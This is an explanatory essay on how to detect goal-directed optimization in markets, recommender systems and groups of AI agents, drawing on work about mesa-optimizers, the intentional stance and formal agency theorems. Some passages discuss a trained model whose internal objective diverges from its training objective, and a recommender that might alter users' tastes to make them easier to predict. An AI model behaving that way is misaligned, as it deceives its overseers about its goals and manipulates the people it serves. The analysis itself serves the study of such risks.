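# Detecting goal-directed optimization in systems unlike humans

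## What is being looked for, and why resemblance to humans is a poor guide

Detecting goal-directed optimization means establishing, from evidence, whether a system steers the world toward some outcome. People do this with one another all day without noticing, but it is harder when the system has little in common with a person, even if it can talk. Examples include a market, in which buyers and sellers arrive at prices that none of them chose; a recommender system, the software that selects which video or post a user sees next; and a group of AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks and message one another.

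An optimizer, in the broad sense, is a process that pushes its surroundings toward outcomes that rank high on some measure, whether or not it represents that measure anywhere. Suspecting that a system contains an optimizer means something different for each of the three systems.

In a market, the suspected optimizer may be one part, such as a firm's pricing program that searches for the price that earns the most, or it may be the market as a whole. Because firms that lose money close and firms that make money grow, the practices that survive tend to be profitable, even if nobody intended that. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets and evolution as nested optimization processes. In a market, competition selects among firms, and managers plan within each one. Finding an optimizer at one level does not show whether there is one at the other.

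The process that trains a recommender system is undisputedly an optimizer, since it adjusts the model's numerical settings to raise some measure, such as the time users spend watching. Whether the trained model is also an optimizer is an open question. It may only predict what a user will click, or it may pick items for their effect on the user, such as shifting the user's tastes toward material that is easier to predict. In the second case, the user is part of the environment the model acts to change.

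The members of a group of AI agents are less mysterious, since somebody usually wrote down a task for each. The interesting question is whether the group steers toward an outcome that no member was assigned. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one agent with one goal predicts its joint behaviour well.

### Optimizers, optimized things, accidents and agents

In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to favour. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability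 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

Going right therefore earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 on average, and going left earns 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. But an observer who sees the mouse go right learns little, because a mouse that always goes right, whether or not the cheese is there, would have done the same.

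A system can have the best possible policy for some utility function by luck. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. If utility is the reduction in water flow, no rock could do better. But nothing fitted the rock to the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the rock would have been the same size and water would have flowed past it.

A bottle cap and a rock can both hold back water, and both are inert, but the cap fits because a designer searched through possible caps and kept one that held water. If bottles had wider necks, designers would have made wider caps. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the cap to separate what a thing was optimized to do from what it optimizes for. The designer optimized the cap to hold water, but the cap itself optimizes for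 nothing. Someone who examined only the cap and the rock, without knowing where they came from, could not find this difference in their origins.

The essay *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* rejects the test that a system optimizes for a goal if the goal's value is higher than it would be were the system absent or randomly scrambled. This test wrongly counts a bottle cap as an optimizer, because the water would spill without it. It also counts a liver as optimizing for its owner's bank balance, because people without a working liver earn very little. The test misses real optimizers too. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which a person does something that a standby would have brought about anyway. Similarly, if a second optimizer is ready to do the same job as the first, removing the first makes no difference to the outcome, even though the first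 is the one that produced it.

An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by a goal it pursues. Most agents are also optimizers, but a system can be one without being the other. Natural selection pushes populations toward organisms that reproduce well, but it pursues no goal; each generation is just the offspring of whichever organisms bred. Conversely, *Unsuccessful agents* argues that a utility-maximizing algorithm is still an agent in an environment where it cannot achieve anything, and that a good formal definition should count it as one. A chess program in a lost position against a flawless opponent searches for a win on every move and never gets one, so anyone judging by results alone would miss it. Kenton and colleagues look instead at whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, which a rock would not do.

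An outcome that looks engineered has two broad explanations, which the essay *Optimisation* calls predictive and selective. Either predictions about how to reach the outcome guided the behaviour, or selection favoured behaviour that happened to reach it. A chemist uses prediction to design an antibiotic, while bacteria become resistant to it through selection, because the susceptible ones die. Many cases involve both, and anything that can predict gained that ability through some earlier selection.

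### Mesa-optimizers

Trained neural networks are a hard case of this mixture. Training is an effective selection process, so a trained network will usually do well on the measure used in training, whatever goes on inside it. Good performance on that measure therefore doesn't show whether the network is like the bottle cap or like the designer.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or policies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Because this definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, no list of inputs and outputs can establish that a system meets it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in this sense (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the counterpart of *meta*). The training process that produced it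 is the base optimizer.

The base objective is what training rewards, while the mesa-objective is what the model's own search uses to rank its options, and no programmer wrote it. The two can agree throughout training and diverge later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to navigate mazes and earns reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. A model that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would behave identically in training, but differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

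The paper's other example is evolution, which produced both plants and humans. It describes plants as following heuristics that selection fixed in advance, whereas human brains also search for ways to reach goals. Those goals differ from what evolution selected for. Few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. The analogy doesn't quite fit the definition, because evolution doesn't store an explicit measure of fitness anywhere. The paper presents it as an evocative comparison that would not survive close scrutiny.

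Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm, and they warn against picturing a small agent hiding inside it. They point to TreeQN, a game-playing system whose designers built a search over future states into the network, and suggest that training could in principle produce something similar on its own.

It is less clear how much the two conditions, internal search and an explicitly represented objective, matter. Mesa-optimizers are a concern because they might push coherently toward the wrong outcome, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they do not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that. A market as a whole fails their definition because it has no single place where an objective is written down, yet it may still push prices and production very hard in one direction. The strict definition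 suits the inside of a trained network, but the broad one is needed for systems that have no such inside to examine.

### The cues people use

Observers do not naturally make any of these distinctions. They rely on cues that work well on other people and animals.

The classic demonstration is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They showed 34 undergraduates a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They then asked the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. All the others described the shapes as living things, usually people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a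 woman.

The figures were pieces of cardboard that someone moved slightly between exposures. The viewers' impression was therefore a false positive for the triangles, though the person who moved the cardboard was an optimizer.

Heider and Simmel also showed the film in reverse to another group of 44, and all but two again saw human actions. The questions must have encouraged this, since they asked what "kind of a person" each shape was. But the stories varied widely, from a prisoner and an executioner to parents quarrelling over a child. The viewers mostly agreed that there were agents on the screen but not on what the agents were after, which leaves an observer little basis for predicting what the agents will do.

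One cue people may use is self-propelled motion. The psychologist David Premack proposed in 1990 that infants treat anything that appears to move by itself as intentional. By that cue, a wind-up toy crossing the floor would wrongly count as intentional. People can make the opposite error with plants, which turn toward light too slowly for anyone to see. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) asked 240 people to rate animals, plants and a rock on how fast they move and on whether they appear to have a mind. On a 115-millimetre scale, humans averaged 108 for mind, the Venus flytrap 32, the sunflower 11 and the rock 6. People saw less mind in a thing the further its speed was from human speed, whether faster or slower.

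The low ratings for sunflowers may be correct, since the question was about minds and sunflowers have no brain. A second experiment avoids this problem. Morewedge and colleagues showed 63 students films of robots, action figures and animated shapes performing the same actions at slow, medium and fast speeds. The students saw more mind in targets that moved at roughly human pace, but playback speed should not change how much mind a robot has. Automated trading can be over in milliseconds and an industry can take decades to reorganize, so a market is unlikely to provide this cue.

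A market also isn't a discrete object that people can see. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) asked people to find a disc, the "wolf", that was chasing another disc while the rest moved at random. They compared separate discs with connected ones and concluded that the detection of chasing is intrinsically object-based, meaning that people see a pursuer when it is a discrete object. People have no comparable instinct for detecting pursuit spread over thousands of traders, or over a ranking model and its users.

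Language may be the strongest cue that a system has goals, but it is as unreliable as the others. A recorded message can apologize for a wait without having any goal of shortening it. A chess program uses no language, yet it is trying to win in as literal a sense as any machine can. Groups of AI agents are hard to judge by this cue because they leave long transcripts in fluent English. Talk of "our plan" is weak evidence of a shared goal, and agents that coordinate only by editing the same files would leave no such talk to find.

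### Efficiency without human features

One cue does not depend on resemblance, and people respond to it from very early in life. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) tested infants with a simple animation in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. The title alludes to Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra (2003) describes the method in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. An infant repeatedly watches a ball jump over an obstacle and come to rest beside another ball, until the infant loses interest. The experimenters then remove the obstacle and show the ball either making the same jump over nothing or going straight across, a movement the infant has not seen before.

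Infants look longer at what they do not expect. Those aged 9 and 12 months looked longer when the ball repeated its familiar jump after the jump had stopped serving a purpose. They showed no such preference in a control version, where the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start and the jump had never served a purpose. The infants seem to have taken the first jump as a means to an end and expected the ball to stop jumping once the jump was pointless.

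Infants could also infer an obstacle they had not seen. In later experiments that Csibra reports, 12-month-olds watched a ball jump over a part of the scene hidden by a screen. When the screen was removed, they looked longer if it revealed empty space than if it revealed an obstacle. They had reason to expect an obstacle only if they assumed that the ball moved efficiently, since physics did not require one.

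Infants can attribute goals to balls that have no faces or limbs, even when the balls do not appear to move by themselves. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), by Csibra, Gergely and three colleagues, found this effect at 9 months, but not at 6, using an animation that gave no sign of self-propulsion. However, 12-month-olds attribute goals more readily to an object that starts moving on its own than to one that another object launches. *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008) found the effect at 6.5 months and identified variability of behaviour as the most important single cue. The object in that study did not always approach its goal in the same way, but each approach was one of the efficient ones available.

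In Csibra's interpretation, an infant needs to relate only the action, the end state and the physical constraints, and need not attribute beliefs or wishes to the ball. A detector for markets and recommender systems would have to do something similar, since efficiency under changing constraints can be judged without reference to bodies or speech.

Taking an efficient path and adjusting it when conditions change is still only a cue to goal-directedness. The ball that the infants watched on the screen had no goal; a programmer had drawn its path. A ray of light bends at the surface of a pond, taking the quickest route between two points, and its path changes if the water level does, but few people would call it an agent. The infants could also see the obstacle, and they could see or easily guess the end state, but with a market or a ranking model, it is unclear what the goal might be or what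 else the system could have done.

Researchers have tried to find better guides than resemblance to humans, using philosophical argument, mathematical theorems, scores computed from observed behaviour, and experiments that disturb a system. Further evidence comes from looking directly for search processes inside trained networks and from studying real markets, recommenders and groups of AI agents.

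## The intentional stance and its critics

The infants who attributed a goal to a ball needed to see only its movements and the obstacles around it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general theory on a similar idea. In his view, whether a system has goals depends on how well people can predict it by treating it as if it had them, regardless of what it looks like. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He was still presenting the theory in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

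### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up and the forces on it. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the observer has to return to the physical stance, because the clock may no longer work as designed.

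An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. A person playing against a chess program can do this without having seen its code. Most positions allow many legal moves, but Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Assuming that the program wants to win therefore rules out most of its legal moves.

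*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2013) disputes that the three stances form a hierarchy with the design stance in the middle, because the design stance is ambiguous. An observer who takes it may be considering what a designer intended, or only what the thing is for. Dennett applies the design stance to hearts and stamens, which had no designer. A trained neural network poses a different problem, since engineers design the training but not the resulting mechanism.

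Assuming that the chess program has a goal yields predictions that the observer had no other practical way to make. Anyone can also apply the intentional stance to a piece of furniture or a stone, but they learn nothing new by doing so. Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and he correctly predicts that it will stay put. Everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

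The thermostat falls somewhere between the lectern and the chess program. We can predict its behavior by saying that it turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, but the rule "on below 20 degrees, off above" also predicts this without mentioning beliefs. Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but points out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, since the same mechanism with other attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

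Dennett then imagines engineers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the mechanism could do and makes it more natural to say that its internal states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett finds no point at which a mere regulator turns into a believer. For someone trying to detect goals, the useful question is how much better they can predict the system by assuming it has a goal than by using the next simplest description. Assuming a goal hardly improves predictions of an ordinary thermostat.

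### When a pattern is real

If prediction is the test, a clever enough observer might never need the intentional stance. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to people than engineers need to attribute them to thermostats. This seems to imply that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited intellects.

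Dennett answers with a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone. But countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not know this would be missing something true about the world. Dennett says observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

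In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more exact with an idea from information theory. He prints several pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program made all of them by printing alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, then adding different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A picture with little noise has a much shorter description, which gives the repeating blocks and lists the dots that break the rule. More noise makes the list of exceptions longer, until the description is no shorter than listing every dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

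Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Applying this rule predicts the grid's whole future perfectly. In principle, someone could use the moving shapes that the rule produces to build a chess-playing computer on a grid of around 10 trillion cells. An observer who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by working out which move was best, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

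Nothing in that grid resembles a chess player, and its one rule contains no reference to winning. An observer can't find the goal just by looking, but has to guess that the grid plays chess and work out which cells stand for which moves. The example is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find goals in very alien systems, but it also suggests that those goals will be hard to notice.

The pattern also need not correspond to a goal explicitly represented inside the system. Dennett compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which birds' wings conform to without containing any statement of them. His test is therefore looser than the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an explicit objective.

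### Same behaviour, different inside

The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine can talk sensibly about anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

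Block's argument about intelligence also applies to goals. A table with a good reply to every chess position would play exactly like a program that searches for good replies, and we could predict both equally well by taking the intentional stance. But the table, like the bottle cap, doesn't optimize anything itself. Small tables of this kind exist for chess endgames. These tablebases record the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults one plays those endings perfectly with almost no search.

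In another of Block's examples, a man plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. An observer who assumed he was a brilliant player trying to win would predict his moves fairly well, but the grandmasters are doing the brilliant planning behind those moves. A shop that copied a competitor's prices could similarly mislead an observer into thinking that somebody at the shop had worked out what to charge.

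Dennett can reply in two ways. He holds that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer, so he could accept that the machine has beliefs. He also argues that a system's behaviour limits what its internal structure could be. Small increases in what a system can handle tend to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A brain that copes with so much in so little space must be using compact, general principles, which a lookup table lacks.

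Block's own figures support this. He estimates that an hour's conversation would require 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also describes a machine that may avoid the combinatorial explosion by calculating the path of every particle in a person's body and using the result to control a robot that behaves as the person would. Block thinks this machine is unintelligent too, but that is much less obvious, because a simulation of the stockbroker would contain whatever pattern the Martians missed in him.

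The table could not fit in the universe, which matters for detection in practice. A system that copes with an enormous variety of new situations cannot have a stored answer for each, so its behaviour is evidence about its internal workings. That evidence rules out a table but does not show what the system uses instead. For a narrow system, such as a pricing program with a handful of inputs, behaviour may not even rule out a table.

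### "Rational" and "belief"

The intentional stance was meant to spare observers from looking for human features, and it partly does. Dennett applies it to clams, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also mentions an electrician who thought of lightning as wanting the best way to ground, and who protected a water pump by making a better path more obvious to it. Dennett takes some of these examples more seriously than others, but none of them depends on a face or a voice.

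The observer relies on human standards again when deciding what the system believes and wants. Dennett's rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires the system *ought* to have. For people, he starts with a list of desires including survival, comfort, food, procreation and entertainment, but nobody has a similar list for a market. An observer who decides that a recommender system wants to keep people watching has probably taken the idea from the company that runs it.

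Another problem is how much rationality to assume. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as necessary, but he admits that even familiar human failings, such as self-deception, can leave no clear answer about what a person believes. It is harder still to know how far to revise for an unfamiliar system, because a system pursuing one goal badly can look just like a system pursuing a different goal well.

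Language lets an observer attribute far more specific beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is a diner who wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which nobody could have guessed if the diner had not said so. Dennett warns that speech also makes people state their beliefs and wishes more precisely than they hold them. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is the best available tool for explaining the behaviour of language models. The stance is convenient, but a language model learned to write from human text, so when it states a goal fluently, an observer is tempted to assume everything that would be true of a person who wrote the same words.

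Dennett removes most of the human content from the vocabulary when he replaces the thermostat's "the room is too cold" with "the A is too F". A belief is then an internal state that varies with the surroundings and guides behaviour, and rational behaviour is whatever leads to high-ranking outcomes given that state. This is close to a policy and a utility function, and the formal versions of the stance take this approach. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, similarly recommends that cognitive scientists treat philosophical theories as starting points for experiments, and considers theories most useful for this when they are not centred on humans.

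People can test only for goals they think of. Dennett observes that creatures with different senses or interests might easily see patterns that people cannot. Human observers will test for goals like profit and attention before stranger ones, so their failure to find a goal is only weak evidence that the system has none.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on certain choices by the observer. They adapt a definition in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Deciding whether a system has each of these properties requires a prior choice, which they consider arbitrary. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

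A thermostat is a good test of the argument. We could draw the system's boundary around only the sensor and the switch, or include the boiler, or even the person who sets the dial. If we leave the person out, the system aims at 20 degrees because somebody set the dial there, but if we include the person, it aims at comfort, and setting the dial to 20 is one of its actions.

Whether a thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. In a model with only the switch, the boiler and the room, the thermostat turns on the heat. If the observer adds the engineer who chose the wiring, the action may seem to start with the engineer. Abel and colleagues take this point from Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledged that their method finds agents only relative to the chosen variables.

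Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees can pass for one that wants to set the temperature to 20 degrees. One could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Adaptivity is no more reliable than goals as a criterion. A working thermostat seems adaptive if we look at its output, which changes with the temperature, but not if we look at the rule it follows, which never changes.

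Some of this relativity is harmless. Different boundaries pick out different systems, and one can be an agent while another is not, without contradiction. The argument over adaptivity ends once the observer specifies what kind of change counts. Causal models can also differ because one leaves out something important, and then they are not equally good.

Goals are the serious case, but here the choice is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. If somebody opens a window in January, the working thermostat runs the boiler for longer and the broken one does not respond. An observer who assumes that both have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees will be right about the working thermostat and wrong about the broken one. The observer can still credit the broken one with wanting to send the same signal for ever but, as with the lectern, this adds nothing to the observation that its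 output is stuck.

Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing a reference frame, and credit the idea to Dennett, but they leave open which principles are defensible. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and do not formally define a reference frame or prove that agency depends on one.

### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or its internals. Among behavioural measures, they mainly criticize the one proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024), which depends on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function.

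Rajcic and Søgaard's first examples modify the familiar mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and of a mouse "collecting" a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. They object that zero is then also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed.

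This is a problem only if zero means that the system has no goal. Zero is the right answer if it means that the behaviour provides no evidence of one. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say such problems could easily be addressed, and point to work that first estimates what a system is capable of and then how much of that capability it uses.

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by offering a choice between them, but there will always be another pair. In practice, nobody needs to distinguish them all. Someone responsible for a recommender system needs to know whether it would change users' tastes to get more clicks, but can ignore many finer distinctions.

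Rajcic and Søgaard next put two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which is a problem for anyone studying markets or groups of AI agents. But this is a limit on what people can compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that the absence of a measurement is not evidence that there is nothing to measure.

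Looking inside the system raises other difficulties. A probe (a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity) may work on one system and fail on another that pursues the same goal through entirely different mechanisms. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that always finds cheese by searching for something yellow need not represent cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings from mouse brains in which cells tracked the animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A researcher who looked only for a stored goal would miss this activity.

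Rajcic and Søgaard support this case with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They infer that networks do not directly encode their goals.

That inference is too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, and running it on examples from both tasks would normally show which one it had learned. The experiment shows only that two kinds of classifier could not identify the task from the weights. The work being criticized also used activations, the values inside a network while it is running, rather than weights. And sorting points into two classes is a poor proxy for having a goal.

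Their recommendations are milder than their title. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind existing measures up front and use the measures only where those assumptions fit, but they do not think the measures are fundamentally misguided. They would rather watch agents in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence, than decide in advance what the goal is. They concede that a simulation may not match how people will use AI agents in the future.

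### Relative but measurable

A realist can accept that goal-directedness is relative to a frame and still deny that it is subjective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Given a frame, a measurement of the passenger's velocity is either right or wrong. Similarly, an observer can specify a system's boundary, a set of variables, a candidate goal and a rival description that mentions no goal. It is then a matter of fact how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than the rival description does.

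The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar argument about interpreting what people think and say, comparing different interpretations to different temperature scales. Air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without anyone doubting that temperature is real. Dennett considers this analogy flawed, for a reason that also applies to velocity. Fahrenheit and Celsius readings never lead to different predictions, because a formula converts one into the other, but two interpretations of the same person can lead to different predictions about what she will do.

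In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories are usually right, and both men dismiss their errors as noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, Jones may have been right just as often as Brown in their other disagreements. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. Nobody has a formula for converting one theory into the other, as physicists have for converting a velocity between reference frames.

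Millhouse (2021) offers a stricter test than Dennett's. It measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern, and favours patterns for which a short program can do the interpreting. One could read the vibrations of a stone as a game of chess, but only with a codebook so long that it contained the game. The test rules out many silly interpretations, but it might not decide between two sensible ones. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, questions whether any line separates real patterns from the rest.

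A new situation can sometimes decide between two interpretations, as blue doors would for the program trained in mazes with red ones. Dennett argues that some pairs of interpretations may have no such test. Where a test does exist, somebody still has to think of it, preferably before the system faces that situation unsupervised.

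## What behaviour can and cannot prove

Dennett thought two interpretations might sometimes fit a person's behaviour equally well. The problem is much worse when an observer assumes nothing about a system, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal.

Given a list of what a system does in every situation, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the system does what is on the list and 0 when it does anything else. The system maximizes this function perfectly. The broken thermostat's supposed goal of sending the same signal forever is of this kind. We can also define a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, which makes every behaviour optimal, even a random one.

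The triviality problem is that every system maximizes some utility function, so maximizing one is no evidence of a goal. Two kinds of function fit any system without explaining its behaviour. A constant function gives every outcome the same utility, so it fits whatever the system does and predicts nothing. The other kind gives the highest utility to a list of the system's actions. It predicts every action, but only because the observer copied them all into the list.

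### Uniquely best behaviour

An observer could set a higher standard by requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. This would exclude the constant function. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) found in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic system meets this standard.

A transducer describes a system by its outward behaviour alone. It gives the probability of each possible next output. Once the system has produced an output and received an input, a new transducer describes how it will behave from then on. The observer knows the whole transducer, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives, so her limits do not come from a shortage of data.

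A teleo-environment is a transducer that takes the system's outputs as its inputs and returns sensor readings to the system. At each step it may also produce a success, which the system cannot see. The best policy maximizes the probability of at least one success. A teleo-environment therefore combines what the observer supposes the system wants with what she supposes it believes about its surroundings. The teleo-environment need not resemble the real surroundings.

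The theorem is that a system is deterministic if and only if its policy is uniquely best for some teleo-environment. A simplified two-step example shows how the proof works. A thermostat starts with the boiler off, takes one reading, then turns the boiler on if the reading is "cold" and leaves it off if the reading is "warm". The observer invents an environment that sends each reading half the time. After each step, the environment produces a success with probability 3/4 if the system has so far done exactly what the thermostat would do. Otherwise the probability is zero.

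The thermostat gets two chances and misses both with probability 1/4 × 1/4, so it succeeds with probability 15/16. A system that always leaves the boiler off gets a second chance only when the reading is warm, so it succeeds with probability 1/2 × 15/16 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 27/32. A system that starts with the boiler on never succeeds, and every other policy also does worse than the thermostat. In the full proof, the steps continue forever, so the prescribed behaviour is certain to succeed eventually, while any other behaviour might fail.

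The same construction works for a thermostat that heats only warm rooms, or for a rock, so the calculation doesn't depend on heating a cold room being sensible.

The other half of the theorem concerns systems that act at random. Suppose a thermostat tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the boiler on when the reading is cold. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always turning the boiler on at that reading and always leaving it off. One of those two policies must do at least as well as the average, so tossing the coin can't be uniquely best.

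McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour that is optimal for some task has no distinctive features. They write that their work "calls into question" whether anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), they call the theorem in a sense a "no-go theorem", but also a challenge that behavioural tests would need to overcome.

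Requiring the supposed beliefs to make sense over time does not help either. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any action and reading, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule for revising probabilities given evidence, but also assumes that success has not happened yet. This assumption is reasonable for a system that needs only one success, because its actions matter only if it has not already succeeded.

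The theorem depends on comparing the system with every possible policy. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. The driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and he cannot remember whether he has passed any. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. This random policy is therefore uniquely best among drivers without memory, but a driver with memory could always succeed by taking the second exit.

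McGregor and colleagues' framework cannot yet show which attributions are better than others, but they suspect that limits of this sort may eventually help. They also doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes any departure from its actual behaviour would be fatal. The theorem therefore rules out defining an agent as something "optimal for some goal in some imaginable world", but we can still ask how much attributing a particular goal to a system improves an observer's predictions.

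### Reading beliefs from internal states

Looking inside the system gives the observer more to check. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) assumes that she knows a machine's internal states and how each input changes them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent receives only indirect signals about the state of the world. The observer proposes a POMDP and an interpretation map, which assigns probabilities about the world to each of the machine's internal states. For the interpretation to hold, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's probabilities must follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also always be the best action given the probabilities assigned to its current state.

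Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. The interpretation map treats the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0, one input changes it to 0.25 and the other to about 0.67. These are exactly the changes that Bayes' rule requires for the proposed decision problem, so the interpretation would not fit a machine that changed its number by an arbitrary rule.

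The beliefs must be consistent, but they don't have to be correct. The definition doesn't include the machine's real surroundings, so a machine can qualify while being completely wrong about the world. It can also qualify without having any effect on the world, if its supposed actions exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo do not consider how the machine came to exist, whereas Kenton and colleagues do in their causal test.

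This approach can refute a specific claim about what a machine believes, but it does not remove the triviality problem. Every machine has an interpretation in which the world has only one possible state and all actions earn the same reward. Under that interpretation, its beliefs never need to change and whatever it does is optimal. Another, less obvious problem is that the reasoning can be in the map instead of the machine. Block's conversation machine only keeps track of what has been typed so far. An observer could map each partial conversation to the beliefs an ideal reasoner would have at that point, and the machine would pass the test on beliefs without doing any reasoning. Requiring the map to be simple, as Millhouse does for patterns in general, would help.

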